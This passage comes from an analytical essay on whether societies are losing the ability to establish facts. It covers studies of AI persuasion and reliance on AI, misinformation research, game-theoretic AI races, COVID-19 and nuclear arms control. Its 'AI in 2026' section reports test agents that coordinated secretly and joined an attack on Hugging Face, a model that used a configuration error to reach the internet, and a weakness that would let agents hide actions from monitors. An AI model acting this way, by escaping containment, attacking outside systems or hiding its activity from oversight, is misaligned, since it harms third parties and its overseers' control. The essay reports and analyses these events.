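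The definition concerns how people arrive at their beliefs rather than whether the beliefs are true. Scientists in a secure society can still be wrong about a new virus for several months, and being right by luck does not make a society secure.

Citizens of rich countries can find more information than ever before, but Seger and colleagues give four reasons why new technology may still make them less secure. Hostile groups and careless individuals can interfere more easily with what others believe. Writers face so much competition for attention that they may sacrifice accuracy to get noticed. Communities that reject outside evidence form quickly and last. People also find it harder to tell which sources deserve trust.

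*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* bases its analysis on workshops where participants worked through invented crises. Such workshops are a good way to find out how a society could fail, but they cannot show how often societies fail or whether failure is becoming more common. Drawing on the workshops, the paper also warns that a remedy for one threat can make another worse. For instance, a government that deletes false posts might convince a closed community that the government has something to hide.

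### The argument that AI causes a decline

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a paper by 30 researchers, argue that AI could damage people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Their argument has six steps:

1. People and institutions increasingly use AI to find information and form beliefs.
2. AI can persuade and manipulate people. Someone may misuse it for this purpose, or it may do so unintentionally, for example by flattering its users.
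3. People hand their thinking over to AI and may lose the ability to do it themselves.
4. People and AI systems learn from each other's output, which narrows the range of ideas that both draw on.
5. Persuasion, reliance and narrowing make one another worse.
6. A society weakened in this way is less able to deal with AI, or with any other danger.

There is strong evidence that AI can persuade people, and some evidence that relying on it can weaken a skill and that using it makes people's work more alike. The claims that these effects compound and that they leave a society unable to respond are still conjecture.

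The last step explains why Yang and colleagues want governments and companies to act soon. A city can measure the pollution in its river and pass a law against it, but people who have lost the ability to settle factual disputes may never agree that anything is wrong. The same step makes the argument hard to refute. If researchers looked for a decline and found none, a believer could say that the decline had already impaired the researchers' judgement. The case therefore has to rest on persuasion, reliance and narrowing, which researchers can test.

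### Persuasion

Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with a stranger who argued for it, and then rated it again (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The stranger was either a person or an AI model, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

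The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

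| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tenth or so of 1,154 people in a persuasion contest | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

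The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were also hardly more likely to feel that the other party had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This is the most worrying result for how societies establish facts, because it suggests that listeners did little to filter out errors. If so, the accuracy of such conversations would depend on the people who build and instruct the AI. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far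 less accurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. So AI could also change what people did, at least when little money was at stake.

Most of the persuasion wore off, however. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A two-point shift could still decide a close vote if it reached enough people, but these participants were paid to sit through a long argument with a stranger, which most voters would quit. Someone who talks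 to a chatbot every day could hear the same argument many times, but the researchers did not test repeated conversations.

Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that after people talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that AI can also effectively talk people into conspiracy theories. The 2024 result is good evidence that believers will respond to facts, but it doesn't show that AI will usually provide them.

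*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophical paper, predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than any person within our lifetimes, and says it may not be reliably truthful. The experiments support the worry that persuasion need not depend on truth. But if AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information, its advantage may stop growing once it supplies information as fast as people can read.

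### Relying on AI to think

People have always used tools to save mental effort, which psychologists call *cognitive offloading*. A shopping list is a harmless example. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts this with *cognitive surrender*, Shaw and Nave's term for accepting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own judgement.

When someone relies on an AI for one judgement, it can affect many of their other beliefs. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of someone who lets an AI tell her which news sources are reliable and then believes what those sources report. She may think she is forming her own opinions on many subjects, though they all depend on an answer from the AI that she never checked.

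Evidence that using AI tools weakens reasoning is limited. In a 2025 study, Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. But people who dislike careful thinking may be more likely to use a tool that does it for them, so AI use may not have caused the lower scores.

In an experiment in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly a thousand secondary-school students to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had one. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, which largely prevented the loss.

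These were teenagers learning a skill, and an adult who already has it may lose it more slowly or not at all. Losing it might not matter much either, since an accountant who has forgotten long division keeps better books with a calculator than her predecessors did by hand. The important question for a society is whether people reach more accurate conclusions with AI than without it, and whether enough of them can still notice when the AI is wrong.

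### Feedback loops

An error can look well supported when many sources have copied it from one another. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how an AI might write a news report that other AI systems then repeat. Suppose three news outlets each have a 1 in 10 chance of making the same mistake. If they work independently, all three will make it in about 1 of every 1,000 stories. If they all rely on the same AI summary, all three will make it in about 1 of every 10, so checking three outlets protects a reader no better than checking one.

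According to the same paper, AI may produce so much information that nobody can verify it without help from another AI. This is possible, but the paper presents it as a scenario and does not measure how often it happens.

There is better evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers gave higher ratings to stories whose writers had received ideas from an AI, but those stories resembled one another more than stories written without AI. The experiment covered only short stories, so it is weak evidence that AI makes people's beliefs about nuclear policy more alike.

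Yang and colleagues think AI has already begun to make ideas more uniform and could later divide societies into separate groups. Both could happen together if people became more like others in their own group and less like people in other groups. But unless the theory specifies when to expect each effect, almost any change in opinion would seem to confirm it.

The mechanisms may also strengthen one another. People who ask the same chatbot about everything give it more chances to persuade them, and it might persuade them to rely on it even more. If enough people did this, the result would resemble the gradual weakening of societies that Liu and colleagues suggest. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare them with a group that used little AI, which is becoming harder to find.

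### How much false news people see

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of what people encountered online and found that most saw very little misinformation. Around the 2016 American presidential election, for example, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. Such sites accounted for between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. Americans, however, estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

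Propaganda that reaches an alarming number of people is often a small share of what they see. Facebook posts by a Russian propaganda organisation reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but made up only about 0.004% of the content in Americans' news feeds.

A small share of people also see most of the false material. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian influence accounts. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Budak and colleagues argue that these people mostly seek it out, and that recommendation algorithms on average push users towards more moderate content.

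These findings are strong evidence against the view that false information overwhelms the whole public, at least in the countries and years studied. But a small group can still do great harm, since one per cent of American adults is more than two million people. Budak and colleagues want platforms to concentrate on heavy users. They also warn that the harm may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is little data. Most of their figures come from before 2022, when chatbots became popular.

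Ecker, Tay and colleagues argue in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* that misinformation does change beliefs and behaviour, and that it looks rare only under narrow definitions. Most of the studies that Budak and colleagues reviewed classify whole websites as trustworthy or untrustworthy, so they miss a politician's lie broadcast by a respected television channel. Donald Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election reached people through speeches and ordinary news coverage as well as social media, so a count of visits to fringe websites would include very little of its spread.

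The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Budak and colleagues accept that politicians and the mainstream media spread false claims, and object mainly to blaming social media for them. If they are right, much of the problem predates social media.

Surveys of what people believe are more worrying than studies of what they see. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The health misinformation crisis is bigger than anyone thought*, reports on a survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries by the public relations firm Edelman. Most respondents believed at least one of six medical myths, which he takes as proof that the problem extends well beyond a fringe. But if only 15% of people believed each myth, independently of the others, 62% would still believe at least one. A single survey also doesn't show that people believed fewer myths in the past.

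Medical researchers have started a larger inquiry, a new Lancet Commission announced in *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (Larson, Dodoo and colleagues, 2026). It is separate from the Commission that compared 17 long-term threats, and an *Expert comment* (2026) from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dates its launch to 27 June. The announcement describes the spread of misinformation on social media as "uncontrolled" and part of a trend that began before COVID-19, and notes that the United Nations and the World Economic Forum rank false information above extreme weather and armed conflict as a short-term threat. Those rankings are based on opinions, so they show how worried experts are rather than how much harm false information does. The new Commission has not yet reported any findings.

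Larson and colleagues identify a weakness in every attempt to count falsehoods. Much of the material that undermines public health stirs up fear or exaggerates a real but small risk without stating anything false. An article about a vaccine's rare side effects could pass a fact-check on every sentence and still leave readers with a badly mistaken idea of the danger.

### Trust

Trust has not fallen everywhere or in every institution, although people often cite falling trust as evidence that societies are getting worse at establishing facts. In 2025 the political scientist Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries. They found that in democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points on average between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about thirteen. People who distrust politicians therefore do not necessarily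 distrust every public institution.

The Pew Research Center found that 87% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020. This fell to 73% in 2023, then rose to 76% in 2024. The size of the fall depends partly on the starting point, because confidence was unusually high in the first weeks of the pandemic.

The Edelman survey also found that trust in medical expertise remains high. According to CIDRAP's *New global health misinformation survey reveals deep divides*, 80% of respondents trusted their doctor for health information and 73% trusted medical scientists and other experts. But confidence in making health decisions fell from 61% to 51% in one year. The sociologist Jennifer Reich suggested that turmoil in American health agencies had led some people to wait until things became clearer. If so, their loss of confidence may be a sensible response to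 unclear advice rather than a sign of poor reasoning.

Trust may have influenced how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic, but more trust is not always better. People who trust a government that lies to them will have less accurate beliefs than people who distrust it. A better test of a society's judgement is whether people trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones, which the average level of trust does not measure.

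### A decline from what?

To show that a society has become worse at establishing facts, researchers need to measure the same ability at two different times. They could, for instance, ask people in several countries every year to judge a similar mixture of true and false reports. Most claims of decline lack such a baseline, and societies may not have been very good at establishing facts in the past. In the 1950s many doctors smoked, and few readers could check what a government told them about a distant war.

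Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2020 report, argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023) that societies need increasing levels of epistemic security because they face more demanding crises. Their ability to establish facts could therefore become inadequate without getting worse. Suppose a country has always scored 60 on an invented scale of epistemic security. That was enough when its worst crises required 50, but it would not be enough for a pandemic or an AI accident that required 70.

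This is close to Einstein's complaint of 1946, and it fits the evidence better than Berlinski's claim of a decline. Its weakness is that nobody has measured the required level either. Seger gives a good reason to expect that level to rise, but without a measurement, people who think existing institutions could cope with the next crisis have no figure to dispute.

Seger's more recent report for the British think tank Demos, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), is gloomier. It describes epistemic security as "ever more difficult to defend" amid realistic fakes and growing distrust. But epistemic security can become harder to defend without getting weaker, if people put more effort into defending it. Banks, for example, face far more online attacks than they did twenty years ago, but they also spend far more on stopping them.

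### AI as an aid to public reasoning

The same technology could also help people establish facts. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* argues that advanced AI will have an enormous effect on how people discover facts, make forecasts and spread information, so it is important to steer that effect early. *AI for epistemics* suggests AI tools that could trace a claim to its original source, show which evidence it depends on and collect the best arguments on each side. But the essay also suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want accurate beliefs, since even a perfect fact-checking tool would do little for someone who didn't want to use it.

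Some tests of chatbots have had reassuring results. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet did, but no more so.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI that read a small group's opinions on a political question, wrote a statement that all the members might accept, and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, a group can agree on a false statement, and the experiment mostly concerned policy questions, which often had no correct answer.

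*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports such uses but warns that people may learn little from an agreement a machine has reached for them. It recommends that people check what the AI produces, that the AI offer several options, and that using it be optional. It also recommends making some tools slightly less convenient, so that users have to think. This fits the results from Turkey, where hints did much less harm than answers. But companies compete to make their products easy to use, and students in a hurry will probably choose a chatbot that gives answers.

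### Damage in particular places

False information has clearly done harm in some places. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes how officials were slow to release information after an attack in the English town of Southport in summer 2024, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. The stories stirred up hatred of Muslims and migrants, and riots followed. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp that Metro Bank was in trouble led some customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. The rumours seemed believable because the bank's share price had fallen.

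A bank run is an especially dangerous case because a false belief can come true. If enough customers think that a bank will fail and take out their money, it may fail. In September 2025, Demos and another British research centre asked 30 experts to work through invented crises, including one that began with a bank run. In it, hostile states spread exaggerated stories about British banks, and small but real thefts then made official reassurances look like a cover-up. When one bank needed emergency support, people took this as proof that the stories had been true. The events in the scenario have all happened separately, but there was no estimate of how likely they are to happen together.

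These cases and the studies of who sees false news are good evidence of local damage, which is worst among small groups of heavy users and in the hours after a shocking event. They do not show that whole societies have become worse at establishing facts. Rumours caused bank runs and riots long before the internet, and the cases do not show that such events have become more common. None of this research found the rapid decline in human intelligence that Berlinski describes.

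A general decline could still have begun without anyone measuring it. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and most of the reassuring data predates this. Local damage can also have global consequences, depending on who is misled. A rumour that misleads a president's advisers during a nuclear alert could be disastrous, while one that misleads 1% of a country's voters may change very little.

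## Are weak responses caused by poor judgement or by incentives?

A government can respond weakly to a danger because it misjudges the danger, or because it judges correctly but has an incentive to take the risk. For example, a minister might keep shops open during an epidemic because she wrongly thinks the new virus is no worse than influenza, or because she knows it is worse but expects voters to punish her for closing shops. Someone who sees only the decision can't tell which explanation is right.

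Poor judgement and political incentives call for different remedies. Better information could change the mind of a minister who underestimates the virus, but a minister who responds weakly out of fear of the voters already has that information.

### Races in which judgement helps and races in which it doesn't

Suppose two countries can each race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. The table shows one country's payoffs, which measure how good it considers each outcome after allowing for the chance of disaster. The other country has the same choice and the same payoffs.

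| This country | Its rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing earns 5 points instead of 4, and if the rival races, racing earns 1 instead of 0. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. Neither has misjudged anything, and both would still race even if their leaders knew the exact risk and could read each other's secret plans. Only a change in the payoffs would stop them. For example, a treaty that took 2 points from any country that raced would make holding back the better choice, whatever the rival did.

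In the *trust dilemma*, winning alone brings only 3, perhaps because the winner might well lose control of what it had built. Each country now prefers to hold back if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races. The choice depends on p, the probability that the rival will hold back:

Value of holding back = 4p

Value of racing = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

In the trust dilemma, a government does better by holding back if the probability that its rival will hold back is above one half. A government that puts this probability at 30% will race, because its expected payoff is 1.6 from racing and 1.2 from holding back. If it learns that the probability is really 90%, it will hold back, because its expected payoff is then 3.6 from holding back and 2.8 from racing. Better judgement of the rival can therefore prevent a race in the trust dilemma, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

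Better judgement of the danger can also change which dilemma a government thinks it faces. Suppose a safe win is worth 6, a disaster is worth −4, and the other payoffs stay the same. If the risk of disaster is 10%, winning alone is worth 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If it is 30%, winning alone is worth 3, as in the trust dilemma. A government that mistook a 30% risk for 10% would race even against a rival that was certain to hold back, and would do worse by its own standards. But if the risk really were 10%, correcting a government that feared 30% would make it race, so accurate judgement makes governments more careful only if the danger is large enough.

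### Which dilemma does an AI race resemble?

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. A government would race to build it only if it thought superintelligence could overpower every other country's armed forces. But that same power would make losing control of the system disastrous, might provoke a rival to attack before the system was ready, and would enable the few people in charge of it to overthrow their own government.

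They also show how a government could accept a risk of extinction without making any error by its own standards. In their example, American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build one. If they were confident that China would hold back, they would prefer to hold back too. But a government that trusted its engineers completely would see little danger in winning, so the race could still be a prisoner's dilemma for it.

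Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out when each situation applies. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If leaders think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both countries race, especially when they are nearly level. If leaders think the harm would be very large, each country pauses whatever the other does. Between these levels of perceived harm, the countries may face a trust dilemma, or the leading country may pause while the other races to overtake it.

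Roussel and colleagues argue that superintelligence is increasingly seen as dangerous, which makes a pause more likely to serve each country's interests. They cite expert statements and polls, including a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. These are better evidence of what experts and voters think than of what governments think. A government that came to see superintelligence as more dangerous might also see it as more powerful, and so be more afraid of losing the race. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

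In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race by having 338 participants play in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

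The researchers had predicted that players would choose the safe option more often if the maximum risk was higher or if they generally disliked risk. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a 90% maximum risk chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so. This fits the view that competition matters more than how people judge the danger. But the researchers found this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test it.

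The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices in some conditions, but the result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own winnings, or they might be less careful because they would suffer only part of the harm.

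### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Better information about a rival can also make a race worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed this in a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance determines, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

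The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if a rival's AI succeeds. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 values it as much as its own.

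Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
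| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip precautions, because that is its best chance of winning. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is at least 1 ahead can take every precaution. Knowing everyone's capability therefore does the most harm when the teams are nearly level. When enmity is lower, as in the last row, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

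These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams cannot make agreements. Most importantly, the information concerns capability, and every team knows exactly how much its precautions reduce the risk. The model therefore does not show that people would be safer if they knew less about the danger itself, or about whether a rival intended to race.

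Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a race that luck can help decide, instead of assuming that the best performer always wins. They found that if a small lead almost guarantees victory, making every country's capability public is more dangerous than letting each country know only its own. If luck matters more, public information is safer, because countries that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the harm when they discover they are close.

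Whether rivals should reveal their progress in AI therefore depends partly on how much luck the research involves, which nobody has measured, and partly on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents another model, reports in its abstract that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the country that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

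### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether countries that looked well prepared would respond well. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th among 195 countries for their ability to deal with an epidemic. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported more than 800,000 deaths from COVID-19 and New Zealand about 50. The American population is about 65 times larger, so its death rate was more than 200 times as high.

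New Zealand is a remote island country that could close its borders, so one comparison proves little. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries up to September 2021. They found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, tended to have fewer infections. If the association were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%.

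Trust may not have caused the lower infection rates, however, because people may trust a government that is competent, and its competence could explain both. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues challenged the finding about preparedness. After adjusting for population age and unreported deaths, they found that countries with higher preparedness scores had lower death rates, except for the United States. Some of the team had helped create the index, but the adjustments are reasonable, since a country with few laboratories will miss many of its deaths. Preparedness probably helped, but it was not enough to make a country respond well.

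Some of the failures were errors of judgement. A public inquiry in Britain concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed a disease like influenza. Nobody in government gained from this mistake. South Korea had learned from a more relevant disease, MERS, which is caused by a virus related to the one that causes COVID-19. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It was testing on a large scale within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases.

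Incentives help explain why governments had prepared so little. In a 2009 study of natural disasters in the United States, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. A politician could therefore understand the benefits of preparation and still neglect it because it wouldn't help win the next election.

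President Trump's early response to COVID-19 is harder to classify, because what he said is consistent with either poor judgement or political incentives. In February 2020, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu. In March, he said he had wanted to play it down to avoid causing a panic. So he does not seem to have misjudged how dangerous it was. He may have misjudged how the public would react, because disaster researchers find that mass panic is rare. But he also faced an election that year and had an obvious interest in keeping people calm about the economy.

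### The missile gap and the end of New START

Americans who feared a *missile gap* around 1960 had clearly misjudged the Soviet Union. After it launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president claiming that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, photographs from spy satellites had helped the agencies lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union may have had as few as four, and the United States was well ahead.

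The satellites corrected the error, but the American build-up continued. The Kennedy administration settled on a force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to the journalist David Halberstam, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that about 450 would serve just as well, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number they could take to Congress without being "murdered". If the story is accurate, misjudgement helped start the build-up, and domestic politics kept it going after officials knew about the error.

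Incentives probably contributed to the error too. The US Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, gave higher estimates of the number of Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did. Its analysts may have believed their figures, but they had less reason to question a high number than a low one.

The United States and Russia must have known what they were giving up when New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, so the expiry was not a simple error. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and both governments had known the end date for five years. Nine days before the expiry, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that it would end nearly 60 years of efforts to limit nuclear competition between them. Its more detailed statement on nuclear risk, *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), urged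 both governments to keep to the main limits anyway, exchange data and start talks at once.

The United States and Russia each had reasons to let New START's limits lapse. The treaty did not cover China, which was quickly building up its arsenal, so some American officials wanted the freedom to deploy more weapons. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and could use arms control as a bargaining chip. The United States was also planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system that Russia and China might want more missiles to overcome.

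However, the situation may have been closer to a trust dilemma than these reasons suggest. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. If both sides preferred mutual limits to an expensive build-up, they needed only enough confidence in each other to continue. Confidence was low because inspections had stopped in 2020 and, according to the Bulletin's board, nuclear rivals had almost stopped discussing how to keep deterrence stable. Without inspections or exchanges of data, each side knows less about the other's weapons. Satellites can still count launch sites but are much worse at counting the warheads inside a missile. An expiry caused by incentives could therefore lead to errors of judgement like the missile gap.

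### AI in 2026

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of error. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it believed were isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that doesn't know what its systems are doing can't weigh the risk properly, whatever its incentives. But competition may have given OpenAI a reason to run such tests before it had built stronger barriers.

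OpenAI's first response looks like learning. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. A pause costs money and lets competitors catch up, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement. It does not prove that OpenAI had put safety ahead of its own interests, because another public breach could have harmed the company more than the delay.

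On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a wider slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down alone. Companies in a trust dilemma would behave this way if they saw the danger but doubted their rivals. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also call for a slowdown that it expected nobody to adopt, so we can't tell from the essay alone which dilemma the companies faced.

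President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues count his administration among the critics of AI regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors, and quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also argue that the administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended. This could be poor judgement, if the danger is real and the administration dismisses it, or something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, if the administration accepts the danger in order to beat China. Public slogans are poor evidence for either explanation, because a politician has reason to sound confident in both cases.

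OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its agents had found no easy route to the internet that would also hide their activity from its monitors.

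The second escape suggests that OpenAI had learned too little from the first, though searching for flaws before they harm someone else is a clear improvement. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether eleven days was enough to make the repairs or whether competition shortened the pause. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated accident.

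On 29 September, during the pause, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It fits on one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The controls are meant to monitor models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and stop them from hacking or unexpectedly getting into other systems. The accord responds directly to the summer's failures, which is some evidence of learning.

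The accord does much less about incentives. It sets no limit on the pace of development, and a company that broke its promise would risk its reputation but no legal penalty. Katzke and Futerman cite public statements as a fairly weak way for rivals to commit themselves. Such a promise would change little in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could help in a trust dilemma, because an outside auditor might convince each company that the others were taking precautions too. Safety audits would also avoid the problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model if they did not reveal how close each company was to winning.

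The government has since moved slowly to put the accord into practice. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials who would coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they would adopt minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have a board committee review compliance.

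It is too early to say whether these promises have changed how the companies develop AI. If a company delayed a profitable model because its auditor objected, that would be good evidence that the accord had an effect. Hiring the auditor would be much weaker evidence, since it costs a large company very little.

### When a misjudgement creates the incentive

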